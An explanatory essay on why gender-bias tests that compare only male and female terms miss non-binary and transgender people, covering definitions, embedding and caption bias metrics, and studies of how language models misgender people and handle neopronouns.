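# Limits of male–female probes in measuring gender bias, and the problem of inferring gender from images

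## Sex, gender and appearance, and how a bias test uses them

A gender-bias test measures how an AI model's output changes when the gender in its input changes. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, ran such a test on a model that takes both pictures and captions as input. They compared captions about a man, a woman and a "person" to find out whether the model links purses with women. No caption refers specifically to someone who is neither a man nor a woman, and "person" could mean anyone. Srinivasan and Bisk acknowledged this gap, writing that gender is not binary and that more inclusive tests were "a critical next step".

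Many tests of gender bias compare two words or two sets of photographs. These tests can find real sexism, but what they can reveal about transgender people, or about women who look unlike most women in a model's training data, depends on how someone sorted the sets. The word "gender" is a poor guide to how they were sorted, because it covers several different things.

### Four things that "gender" can mean

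Sex is the bodily category. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a National Academies report for the US National Institutes of Health, defines it by a cluster of traits: external genitalia, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary sex characteristics. In practice, someone looks at a newborn's genitalia and writes down "female" or "male", which the report calls "sex assigned at birth". Others object to "assigned" because, they argue, a midwife observes a baby's sex rather than assigning it. Both sides would probably accept "recorded".

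Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or another gender. A cisgender person's identity matches the sex recorded at birth, and a transgender person's differs from it. Non-binary people do not identify exclusively as a man or as a woman. The National Academies panel counts them as transgender, but notes that not everyone who fits its definition calls themselves transgender.

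Gender expression is how a person presents through clothes, hair, make-up and manner. In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) give examples from contemporary Western societies of a man who wears visible make-up and a woman who has short hair and wears no make-up. Both are gender-nonconforming, meaning they depart from what people expect of their gender, but this does not reveal anything about their gender identity.

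Perceived gender is the gender that an observer or a program assigns to someone from appearance. It depends on the observer as well as the person, so one person can have several perceived genders at once. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to cues other than appearance. It gives the hypothetical example of Alex, a cisgender woman whom people might take for a man when they read her name and for a woman when they see her.

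Four invented people show how far these quantities can come apart.

| | Sex recorded at birth | Gender identity | Gender expression | Perceived gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Female | Woman | Short hair, dark suit, no make-up | A man, to strangers at a distance; a woman, to colleagues |
| Daniel | Female | Man | Beard, shirt and tie | A man, to nearly everyone |
| Lewis | Female | Man | Long hair and a blouse at work, where he has told nobody | A woman |
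| Robin | Male | Non-binary | Short hair, jeans | A man |

Daniel and Lewis are both transgender men, but strangers take Daniel for a man and Lewis for a woman. A program that sorted the four photographs by appearance might well put Ruth with the men and Lewis with the women. Even a careful viewer could not distinguish Robin's photograph from one of a cisgender man with the same haircut.

Published research often doesn't distinguish these concepts clearly. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a survey of how research on information access handles gender, distinguishes identity from expression, and a person's own expression from how others perceive it. But it groups identity and expression together for the papers it reviews, because their gender data came from so many different sources.

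### What words, self-reports and photographs can supply

A probe is a controlled input, such as a word, sentence or photograph, that a researcher gives to a model to see how its response changes with one attribute. Two sentences that differ only in "man" and "woman" make a pair of probes. A bias benchmark is a fixed set of probes with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. They measure the responses against a baseline, often the response to a neutral term (one without a gender, such as "person"). Without a baseline, a researcher who sees different responses to "man" and "woman" cannot tell which response is unusual.

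The word "woman" in a bias test refers to no particular person, and readers differ over what it means. Dong and Wang use it for a gender identity unless they specify otherwise. The Social Research Institute's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, which the British government commissioned and Professor Alice Sullivan of University College London led, uses "women" as a synonym for adult human females. A model learns from text by people who hold either view and by many more who have never considered the matter, so its response to "woman" presumably blends all of these uses. Phrases such as "a transgender man" or "a woman in a suit" are more exact, but people can still misunderstand them. Sullivan's team points to evidence that some people take "trans woman" to mean a female who identifies as a man, the reverse of the intended sense.

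Self-reports can supply either gender identity or sex, provided the question makes clear which is meant. The National Academies panel favours two separate questions, one on sex at birth and one on current gender, because comparing the answers identifies a wider range of transgender people than asking "are you transgender?" does. It advises against adding "transgender" as a third answer to a male-or-female question. Daniel, for example, would have to choose between "male" and "transgender" when he might reasonably want to tick both. A self-report also depends on who is asking. Lewis might answer differently in an anonymous survey than on a staff form.

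A photograph shows whatever gender expression is visible in the frame, and a viewer's reading of it is perceived gender. It does not show gender identity, and it indicates sex only through features that tend to go with one sex or the other. Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender label from a face or other signal, often relies on these features. Its developers mean to sort women from men, but the output corresponds at best to female and male. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), for example, acknowledges that "sex" would be the more appropriate term for what it studies, but keeps "gender" for consistency with earlier papers.

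A photograph can be labelled with a person's gender identity if that person has stated it. Srinivasan and Bisk used only pictures of people who identified themselves as male or female. The labels in such a dataset come from those statements and could not have been determined from the pictures alone.

None of the four quantities is right for every purpose. An interviewer who discriminates reacts to the candidate in person, and a recruiter sifting applications reacts to a name. A man who harasses women in the street may also harass a non-binary person whom he takes for a woman. Dong and Wang recommend measuring perceived gender in these cases. They prefer self-reported identity for a study of wage differences, and they class perceived gender from scraped photographs as invalid for that purpose. They consider a measure valid if it captures the quantity that the discrimination depends on.

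### The disagreement over sex and gender

People also disagree, often bitterly, about which quantity should come first when somebody decides who counts as a woman or a man.

On one view, "male" and "female" refer to sex. The Social Research Institute's review describes human sex as binary, fixed at conception and unchangeable, and gender identity as a sense that some people have and others do not. Supporters of this view argue that sex means the same thing in every decade and jurisdiction, whereas the legal rules for changing a sex marker vary, and that medicine, crime statistics and research on pay all need data on sex. Sullivan's team also wants data on transgender people, with sex and gender identity recorded in separate fields so that analysts can tell their effects apart.

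Several authorities have taken a similar view of sex. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) that "man", "woman" and "sex" in Britain's Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex, reasoning that the Act's provisions on pregnancy and single-sex services would not work otherwise. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled that schools may define girls' and women's sports teams by biological sex, as laws in 27 states do. The US executive order *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (Federal Register, 2025) begins with an attack on "ideologues who deny the biological reality of sex".

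On the other view, identity has priority. Quaresmini and Zanotti state that anyone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. Dong and Wang argue that people have a first-person authority over their own gender that no outside observer can override, and cite transgender advocates' concern that any other starting point can lead to excluding trans women from womanhood. The National Academies panel takes a more moderate position. It concludes that gender is associated with sex but not reducible to it, and that data on gender are often more useful for monitoring discrimination. It therefore recommends that the National Institutes of Health collect gender by default, and sex only where bodily traits matter. Sullivan's team instead recommends collecting sex by default.

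The two sides disagree about facts as well as priorities. The National Academies panel estimates that 1.7 per cent of people have intersex traits, meaning that their sex traits do not all correspond to a single sex. The Social Research Institute's figure is 0.018 per cent of births, nearly a hundred times smaller. Much of the gap comes from the definition, since experts disagree about which conditions to include. Sullivan's team adds that people with these conditions still have a sex, so in its view sex would be binary even if the larger figure were right.

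The argument continues. In February 2026, the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* announced the first peer-reviewed academic response to Sullivan's review. The Glasgow researchers warn that a single binary model of sex could damage research quality and threaten transgender people's rights. Block (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for transgender rights, called the US sports ruling a "heartbreaking loss" in *Your Questions Answered* and objected that many of the state bans permit invasive sex testing. Reberkenny (2026), in *Three overlooked court rulings limited White House anti-trans policies*, reported that other federal rulings had limited or temporarily blocked the administration's measures.

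A bias test cannot settle this disagreement, but its makers can state what it measured, and both sides have reason to insist that they do. Suppose a benchmark's makers labelled photographs "men" or "women" by appearance. A reader who goes by sex would object that Daniel is labelled a man, while one who goes by identity would object that Lewis is labelled a woman. Both would object if Ruth, who is a woman by either definition, were labelled a man. Neither can estimate the extent of the mislabelling without knowing that the labels came from onlookers.

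The two official reports agree on this point. The National Academies panel's rule is that "one construct should not be used as a proxy for another". Sullivan's team rejects questions that combine sex with gender identity and requires any record of sex based on observation to be labelled as such. Perceived gender also matters in law, even when sex is defined biologically. The UK Supreme Court stated in the same judgment that a trans woman can claim sex discrimination because others perceive her to be a woman.

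### Three ways a test can fail people

A comparison of "man" with "woman" has no category for Robin, so repeating it won't show how the model treats non-binary people. Pay reporting can have the same gap. Large British employers must report the difference in pay between men and women, but government guidance lets them leave out staff who identify as neither. The Social Research Institute's review, which takes a side in the debate, criticises this because nobody can check whether non-binary males and non-binary females fare differently at work.

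In other cases, a category hides a group within it. Suppose that a benchmark contains 1,000 photographs of men, 20 of them transgender, and that a program labels 10 of those 20 wrongly along with 10 of the other 980. The benchmark's makers report 98 per cent accuracy for men, but accuracy for transgender men is 50 per cent, which readers cannot work out from the published score. The makers need to know which men are transgender and report their results separately. They do not need a new category, since Daniel already has a correct one, and adding a category can even create the same problem. Dong and Wang point to classification schemes that group genderqueer, non-binary and gender-nonconforming people together, so that one number covers people with little in common. In health records, the hidden fact can be sex. According to Sullivan's team, some transgender patients in Britain have missed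 invitations to screening because their records no longer show their sex.

A program or annotator can also choose the wrong label for a person when the right one is available. If the label is meant to give the person's gender, this is misgendering, which means referring to or classifying a person as a gender that is not theirs. It happens to transgender people, and Quaresmini and Zanotti stress that it also happens to cisgender people whose expression is nonconforming, as it does to Ruth. Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is meant to describe. "Strangers took this person for a woman" is true of Lewis, but "This person is a woman" contradicts his identity. A reader who defines women by sex would still accept the second statement.

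When a two-label program returns "man" for Robin, better accuracy would not help, because neither label is right. A more accurate program could classify Ruth correctly, but the benchmark may not detect when this one gets her wrong. If annotators labelled the photographs by eye, they may also have taken her for a man, and the benchmark would then count the program's answer as correct.

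## How tests built on the words "male" and "female" work, and what they cannot register

A test that uses only words avoids the problem of mislabelled photographs, because the researcher chooses the gender in the input. Most such tests use male and female words as the two options, and the score is the difference between the model's responses to them.

### The direction from "he" to "she"

The design grew out of research on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow, often in about 300 dimensions. A program calculates these numbers from which words occur near one another in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar arrows. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite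 directions.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a word embedding made from Google News articles. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", which seems reasonable, but also roughly the same vector as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

They then subtracted "he" from "she" and measured how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. American crowd-workers rated how stereotyped the occupations were, and their ratings correlated moderately with these positions, at 0.51.

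A single pair of words can be unreliable ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb), so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, among them "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They calculated the direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences, and used it to define a measure of bias:

DirectBias = the average of |cos(w, g)|^c over every word w that ought to be neutral

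The number c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, a list of 327 occupations scored 0.08. A score of 0 would mean that every occupation was perpendicular to the gender direction.

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares sets of words instead. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, described it in a draft of a paper that *Science* published in 2017. They adapted it from a psychological test that times people as they pair words, on the theory that people are quicker to pair things they already associate. WEAT uses cosines in place of reaction times. For a word w, a set A of male words and a set B of female words, the association is

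s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

If "algebra" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.22 with the female ones (invented figures), its association would be 0.08 towards male. The researcher calculates this for a set X of mathematical words and a set Y of artistic words, and then works out an effect size:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

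The largest possible effect size is 2. To see whether chance could explain a result, the researcher repeatedly reshuffles the words of X and Y into two new sets and counts how often the difference is larger than the original. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.06 linking male words with mathematics and female words with the arts. In a test with first names, such as "John" and "Amy", the effect size linking male names with careers and female names with family was 1.81.

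*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, so the associations may be weaker than their scores suggest. But the associations clearly reflect something outside the embedding. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupation words in a similar way, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

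### Masked captions: Srinivasan and Bisk's test

Newer models compute a different vector for a word in each sentence, so researchers often test them with whole sentences. Srinivasan and Bisk tested VL-BERT, a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text), by hiding a word in a caption. Given "The man is drinking" followed by a blank, the model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank, including "beer". If E is the hidden object and g is the gender in the input, the association score is

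S(E, g) = ln [P(E | g) / P(E | neutral)]

Here P(E | g) is the probability of the object given that gender, and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive score means that the gendered input makes the object more probable than the baseline does, and a negative score means the reverse. The bias score is the difference between the two association scores:

B(E) = S(E, f) − S(E, m)

A positive B means the object is associated with women, and a negative B means it is associated with men. The baseline depends on which of three sources of bias Srinivasan and Bisk wanted to isolate.

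| Source of bias | Input | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pictures with captions | A caption about a man or woman, without an image | The same caption, given to the text-only model BERT |
| Wording of the caption | A caption about a man or woman, with an image | The same image, with "person" in the caption |
| Content of the image | A picture of a man or woman, with "person" in the caption | The same caption, without an image |

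Their case study used three pairs of objects: purse and briefcase, apron and suit, wine and beer. For each object they collected 12 images, six of men and six of women.

Changing the word in the caption had its clearest effect on the purse, which became much more probable with "woman" than with "person" and much less probable with "man". VL-BERT also gave higher probabilities to purses and aprons when the picture showed a woman, and to briefcases and beer when it showed a man. Changing the word or the person pictured made little difference for suits and wine. In some cases the model followed the stereotype instead of the picture and favoured a word for something that was not there.

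Training on pictures shifted the objects' associations towards men overall. The briefcase became more strongly associated with both genders, with a larger increase for men, while the purse became more associated with men and less with women.

Six pictures per gender is a small sample, so Srinivasan and Bisk also ran a larger test without pictures. They asked ten people about 50 objects and kept the 40 that a majority labelled as stereotypically masculine or feminine. For most of the 40, the sign of VL-BERT's bias score agreed with the stereotype. Most scores had also shifted towards men compared with BERT's, although VL-BERT still linked cats with women and cigars with men. This is decent evidence that the model had learned familiar stereotypes about men and women, but the test could hardly have found any other kind, because the researchers used only objects that people had labelled as masculine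 or feminine.

Srinivasan and Bisk wanted both training data and tests to be more inclusive. They also wrote that the biases they found raise "even more serious concerns" for non-binary, transgender and gender-nonconforming people. That may well be true, but their experiment has no probe that could confirm it.

### The neutral baseline cancels out

The word "person" seems to give the test a third point of reference. In the bias score for captions, it disappears:

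B(E) = ln [P(E | woman) / P(E | person)] − ln [P(E | man) / P(E | person)] = ln [P(E | woman) / P(E | man)]

Srinivasan and Bisk give this simplification themselves. The no-image baseline cancels from the image score in the same way, but the baselines in the training score do not, because BERT gives "man" and "woman" separate probabilities. The training score reduces to the change in the woman-to-man probability ratio between BERT and VL-BERT, which still involves only two genders.

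An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose a model ends "The … is carrying a …" with "purse" at the probabilities below, and its developers then retrain it to remove the bias.

| Who the caption is about | P(purse) before | S before | P(purse) after | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.02 | −0.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Woman | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Person | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
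| Non-binary person | 0.005 | −2.08 | 0.005 | −2.08 |

Before retraining, B is 0.69 − (−0.69), or ln 4 ≈ 1.39, because the model assigns a purse four times the probability for a woman that it does for a man. After retraining, B is 0, and the developers can report that they have removed the bias. But the probability for a non-binary person is still only an eighth of that for a "person", which gives a score of ln 0.125 ≈ −2.08. This gap was the largest in the table before retraining, and it has not changed.

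Changing the value for "person" would also leave B the same. If the value were 0.4 instead of 0.04, B would still be 1.39 before retraining and 0 afterwards.

The separate S scores keep the baseline, and Srinivasan and Bisk plotted them for their six objects. A score for "non-binary person" could be added to those charts as another bar, but it could not be included in B. The score would need careful interpretation, since a model may respond oddly to a phrase just because it is rare.

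### Why the middle of the axis looks neutral

Tests on embeddings have a similar limitation. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted neutral words such as "nurse" to be equally distant from "he" and "she", which is a sensible aim for job titles. But equal distance does not show that a term is neutral, or that a model treats the people it describes neutrally.

A male–female axis records only a term's position between its two ends. Suppose that "person" has a cosine of 0.6 with both "he" and "she", while "non-binary" has a cosine of 0.1 with both, perhaps because the training text rarely uses "non-binary" in the same contexts as the pronouns. Subtracting one cosine from the other gives both terms a score of 0, even though "person" is close to both pronouns and "non-binary" is close to neither. "Non-binary" would still score 0 if it were close to words for illness or crime, provided that those words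 were also balanced between "he" and "she".

First names can also score near the middle. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 names that both women and men use, including Kelly, Taylor and Robin. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among the people with each name. A name near the middle is therefore probably one that women and men share, and its score does not show whether a particular Robin is non-binary.

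The same ambiguity affects recent tests of vision-language models. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) scored the internal vectors that a model computes for patches of an image. For each patch, they found the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms, counted each male term as −1 and each female term as +1, and took the average, so ten of each gives 0. They describe such scores as balanced or as showing no detectable association, which are different findings. They acknowledge that their word list is binary and that they have not validated the method for other categories.

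Even the word "male" fell on the female side of the gender axis in Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding, although not as far along as "female". They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the reason. Writers tend to specify "male" where readers would otherwise assume a woman, so a word's position depends on the contexts in which people choose to use it as well as on what it means.

### "Male" and "female" do not separate cisgender from transgender people

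Srinivasan and Bisk call "male" and "female" traditional proxies for cisgender men and women. But the words do not exclude transgender people. "The man is carrying a purse" could equally describe a cisgender man or Daniel, the bearded transgender man in the earlier example. If "male" and "female" refer to sex, Daniel instead falls under "female", alongside cisgender women.

Because cisgender people are far more numerous, they presumably dominate what a model learns about "man" and "woman". As a rough illustration, suppose that 1 per cent of the men in the training text are transgender, that the model would give "purse" a probability of 0.08 for them and 0.02 for other men, and that its probability for "man" is the weighted average. That average is 0.0206, so the fourfold difference for transgender men raises the logarithm of the probability by only 0.03, compared with a bias score of 1.39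 in the purse example. Language models do not literally average in this way, but a comparison of "man" with "woman" would have to be extraordinarily precise to detect such an effect, and even then could not attribute it to transgender men.

Some tests also assume that gender words indicate what kind of body a person has. Bolukbasi and colleagues list "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as a gender-appropriate parallel to "she" and "he". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) objects that tests of this kind conflate sex characteristics with linguistic gender, as though nobody with ovaries could be "he". Someone who defines men and women by sex would reply that ovarian cancer is a disease of females whatever pronoun the patient uses. Both sides could agree that "she" and "he" are a poor way to test what a model has learned about ovaries.

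Researchers disagree on what "male" and "female" stand for. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) avoids the words because they more commonly denote sex, and sorts models' guesses about the writer of a text into girl, boy and non-binary. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, use "female" and "male" for perceived gender. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compare the gender of characters in generated stories with official employment figures, which classify workers by sex. The mismatch probably makes little difference to the percentage of nurses who are women, but it means that these studies' results for "male" cannot be treated as measurements of the same thing.

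### The case for keeping two terms

Most tests of gender bias still use only male and female terms. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from the previous ten years and found that 151 dealt with gender. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* cites a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language processing, over 93 per cent of which treated gender as binary. Of the 106 studies covered by *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), 72 used only male and female terms, 18 included non-binary identities and eight included transgender identities.

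Comparisons between men and women are still worth making because they keep revealing bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave four vision-language models pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. When asked to describe the pictures, three of the models almost always avoided giving a gender. When asked to guess "male or female", the models answered "male" for 88 to 97 per cent of the hairdressers, although 92 per cent of American hairdressers are women. For several occupations, the internal scores leaned female in the middle of the network, but the answer was still "male".

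Text can produce the opposite pattern. Gadhia and colleagues had the language model OLMo 3 write stories about workers without specifying their gender. The characters were women more often than US employment figures would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs. This tendency grew with each stage of training after the first, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the original model. Neither result required a third gender term, and adding one could not have replaced the comparison.

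The usual justification for using only two terms is a lack of data. Gadhia and colleagues treat gender as binary because the employment figures are binary, though they acknowledge that gender identity is not. This is a fair reason for the part of their study that compares characters with the workforce, since there is no official percentage of non-binary plumbers, for example. It is a weaker reason for the part in which they specified a character's gender and measured how varied and how positive the stories were. They could have specified a non-binary character there, because those measurements didn't require employment figures. Their program for reading gender from the stories also had only the labels "male", "female" and "none", so it would probably have labelled a non-binary character "none", along with characters whose gender could not be determined from the story.

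Photographs are harder to find than words. Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues (2023) assembled 690 images of people at work for *VISOGENDER*, which tests whether models match the people shown with "his" or "her". They dropped occupations for which they could not find enough pictures of both men and women, and they note that transgender and non-binary people are underrepresented in their dataset and others like it. Enough pictures of non-binary people in each occupation would surely have been even harder to find.

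Other researchers made their data binary by filtering it. Xiao and colleagues built GenderBias-VL from 5,924 pairs of generated pictures, each showing the same worker as a man and as a woman. They chose a binary framework "to facilitate analysis" and discarded pictures that an image classifier did not sort into the intended gender. This filtering makes the comparison between men and women cleaner, but it also removes pictures of people whose appearance doesn't clearly suggest either, such as women who look like Ruth.

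Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, go further and call the output of a text-to-image model (one that generates pictures from a written prompt) "inherently binary", because a generated person must have gender attributes. But a person in a picture can look androgynous. The output is binary in their experiment because they labelled each picture by asking another model whether the person looked like a male or a female. They also say that their method for reducing bias could extend to more than two categories.

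A better argument for two-term tests is that a benchmark is more useful if its scores mean the same thing from year to year, and two-term scores now go back a decade. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, say they use binary categories "following previous work". This let them test six models on four existing datasets, including VISOGENDER, with one simple measure, the error rate for men minus the error rate for women. On one task, this gap went from −27.5 to 27.2 percentage points for the model MiniCPM after they showed it eight examples that featured only women. It had been making more errors on women and now made more on men. But researchers can keep reporting the old score for comparison and report others beside it.

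The two-term score also can't be compared across all languages. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* notes that Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka", so a Finnish version of that probe would compare a sentence with itself.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) counts a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to men and women. The paper defends this standard on the grounds that nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender and that a 50:50 split is clear, consistent and quantifiable. These reasons apply equally to an even split among three groups, so they support an equal baseline but don't show that there should be two groups.

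Small groups also reduce statistical power, the ability to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose a model makes errors on about 10 per cent of photographs and a benchmark contains 500 men and 500 women. A gap of 4 percentage points between their error rates would be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. If the benchmark compared 20 transgender men with 980 other men, the gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be significant. Small groups are therefore a serious obstacle for tests that use photographs, although researchers sometimes accept small numbers when comparing men and women. VISOGENDER has five single-person images per gender for each occupation, and Srinivasan and Bisk had six per gender for each object. Captions do not have this problem, because a researcher can write a thousand about a non-binary person as easily as about a man.

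## What language tests find when other gender terms are added

Researchers who add terms such as "non-binary", "transgender" and "they" to language tests find failures that comparing "man" with "woman" cannot detect. A model may use the wrong pronoun for someone, link a group with a hostile stereotype, or treat people as a medical or legal issue when nobody asked about medicine or law. Each failure can occur without the others. The causes are harder to establish because many of the added words are rare, and models handle rare words badly whatever they mean.

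### Non-binary words in early models

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, began by surveying 19 non-binary people familiar with AI. Respondents tried public demonstrations of three tools: one that finds names in text, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and one that translates. They were then asked what harm, if any, each tool could do to non-binary people. For every tool, more than 84 per cent could think of an undesirable outcome. Misgendering came up for all three, and respondents considered the harms from translation the most severe. One suggested harm was a recruitment program rejecting a CV because it doesn't recognise the applicant's chosen name as a name. A survey of 19 people, 17 of them white, cannot show how common such harms are, and Dev and colleagues mainly wanted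 to find out whether their questions worked.

They also counted pronouns in English Wikipedia, which models learn from. It contained over 15 million uses of "he" and 4.8 million of "she", but only about 4,500 of "xe". "Xe" and "ze" are neopronouns, recently coined pronouns that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". Most uses of these words were not as pronouns, since "Xe" is also the name of an organisation and "ze" is a Polish word. In a word embedding trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "he" included "his" and "man", while those of "xe" were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx".

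In the embedding, "doctor" had a cosine of 0.81 with "man", 0.79 with "woman" and 0.04 with "nonbinary". A test that used only "man" and "woman" would find a gap of 0.02 and miss the gap of about 0.75 between those terms and "nonbinary". Words that are rare in the training text tend not to end up close to any particular word, and "nonbinary" was not close to "nurse" or "engineer" either, so the larger gap doesn't mean that the embedding had learned a prejudice against non-binary doctors.

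Rarity is a less convincing explanation for another of their results. Dev and colleagues used WEAT, which compares sets of words, to measure how close gender terms were to pleasant and unpleasant words. Terms for men and women were closer to the pleasant words than terms for transgender and non-binary people were, with a score of 0.916. Words near "man" included "good" and "great", and words near "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". If the only problem were that "transman" was rare in the training text, the word should have been about equally far from the pleasant and unpleasant words. But a vector calculated from few sentences is unstable, so a handful of hostile web pages or articles could strongly affect it.

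### How models split rare words

In newer models, a program called a tokenizer first divides text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer breaks rarer ones into fragments.

Dev and colleagues gave BERT a sentence containing "his", "her", "their", "xir" or "zir", followed by a sentence about the same person with the pronoun missing. BERT's first choice was correct 86 per cent of the time for "he", 79 per cent for "she", 52 per cent for "they", and never for "xe" or "ze". The two zeros are very weak evidence about bias, because the blank takes a single token and BERT has tokens for "he" and "she" but none for "xe" or "ze".

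Splitting also affects tests that measure how probable a word is. If a tokenizer splits "nonbinary" into "non", "bi" and "nary", and the model gives these fragments probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the whole word is their product, 0.00018. Each extra fragment multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so long and unusual words tend to score low.

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of gender terms with those of 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 model consistently gave "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than the median random noun. The nouns had 9 to 13 letters, about as many as the gender terms, so length is probably not the reason. The result is rather striking because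 "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" is not even grammatical, but the model may have seen "windscreen" far more often than "genderfluid". The finding is good evidence that T5 had barely learned these words as descriptions of people, but it does not show whether T5 had learned to disparage the people they describe.

### Wrong pronouns

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models use a person's pronouns after a text has stated them. A typical item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and then leaves a blank where one of them belongs. The model chooses the most probable of 11 options, all in the right grammatical form: "he", "she", "they" or one of eight neopronouns. The 3.8 million items combine 500 first names with different sentences and ways of stating the pronouns.

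Across models from seven families, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent for "he" and "she", 34.2 per cent for "they" and 7.7 per cent for neopronouns. The neopronoun result is slightly below the 9.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 11 options.

Some of the low accuracy on neopronouns was due to unfamiliarity. When Hossain and colleagues put 20 solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5 to 64.7 per cent. But adding examples also reduced its accuracy on "they" from 92.5 to 80.7 per cent, so this is not a dependable remedy.

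The models also made mistakes with "he" and "she", which are among the most common words in English, so word rarity can't explain these errors. When a text stated that someone's pronoun was "he", the models used it correctly for 92.1 per cent of people with typically male names but only 34.7 per cent of people with typically female names. For "she", accuracy was 91.4 per cent with female names and 44.2 per cent with male names. The models had evidently learned a link between names and pronouns that was strong enough to outweigh an explicit statement. A transgender man who has kept the name Katherine would often encounter this error. A test that uses only "he" and "she" can detect it if it includes people whose names and pronouns don't match the usual pattern.

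Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, examined text that models generate. Their dataset, TANGO, contains 2,880 prompts adapted from the Nonbinary Wiki. One begins "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film." The model continues the text, and a program checks whether the first pronoun in the continuation matches the one in the prompt.

| Test | Model | "He" and "she" | "They" | Neopronouns |
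|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues | BERT | 86% and 79% | 52% | 0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Average of seven families | 76% | 34% | 8% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 96% | 95% | 74% |

The tests differ too much to compare BERT with ChatGPT meaningfully, but the order is the same within each row. The last two rows show how quickly such results go out of date. ChatGPT used "they" almost as reliably as "he" and "she", and the researchers could not say why it did so much better than the older models.

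The older models often failed to treat neopronouns as pronouns. When they used "fae" as the subject of a sentence, they put "the" or "a" in front of it 43 per cent of the time, as if it were a noun. ChatGPT almost never did this. People have trouble with these words too. The crowd-workers who checked the models' output got 45 per cent of the neopronoun questions wrong before Ovalle and colleagues gave them a short lesson, and 17 per cent wrong afterwards.

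"They" is a common word, but it rarely refers to a named person. The older models used it more consistently after a description of a stranger, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than after a name (0.67 versus 0.22 for one model). English speakers have used "they" for an unknown person since about the 1300s, so the models had plenty of examples of that use. A pronoun's frequency in the training text can therefore be misleading, because most of the examples may be of a different use.

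*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary task, rewriting someone else's text. A hundred native English speakers wrote 640 short messages and notes, each about a person identified by a name, job, title or family relationship. In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each one into journalism and to make it funnier. They distinguished misgendering, which changes a gender stated in the original, from gendering, which adds a gender the original left out.

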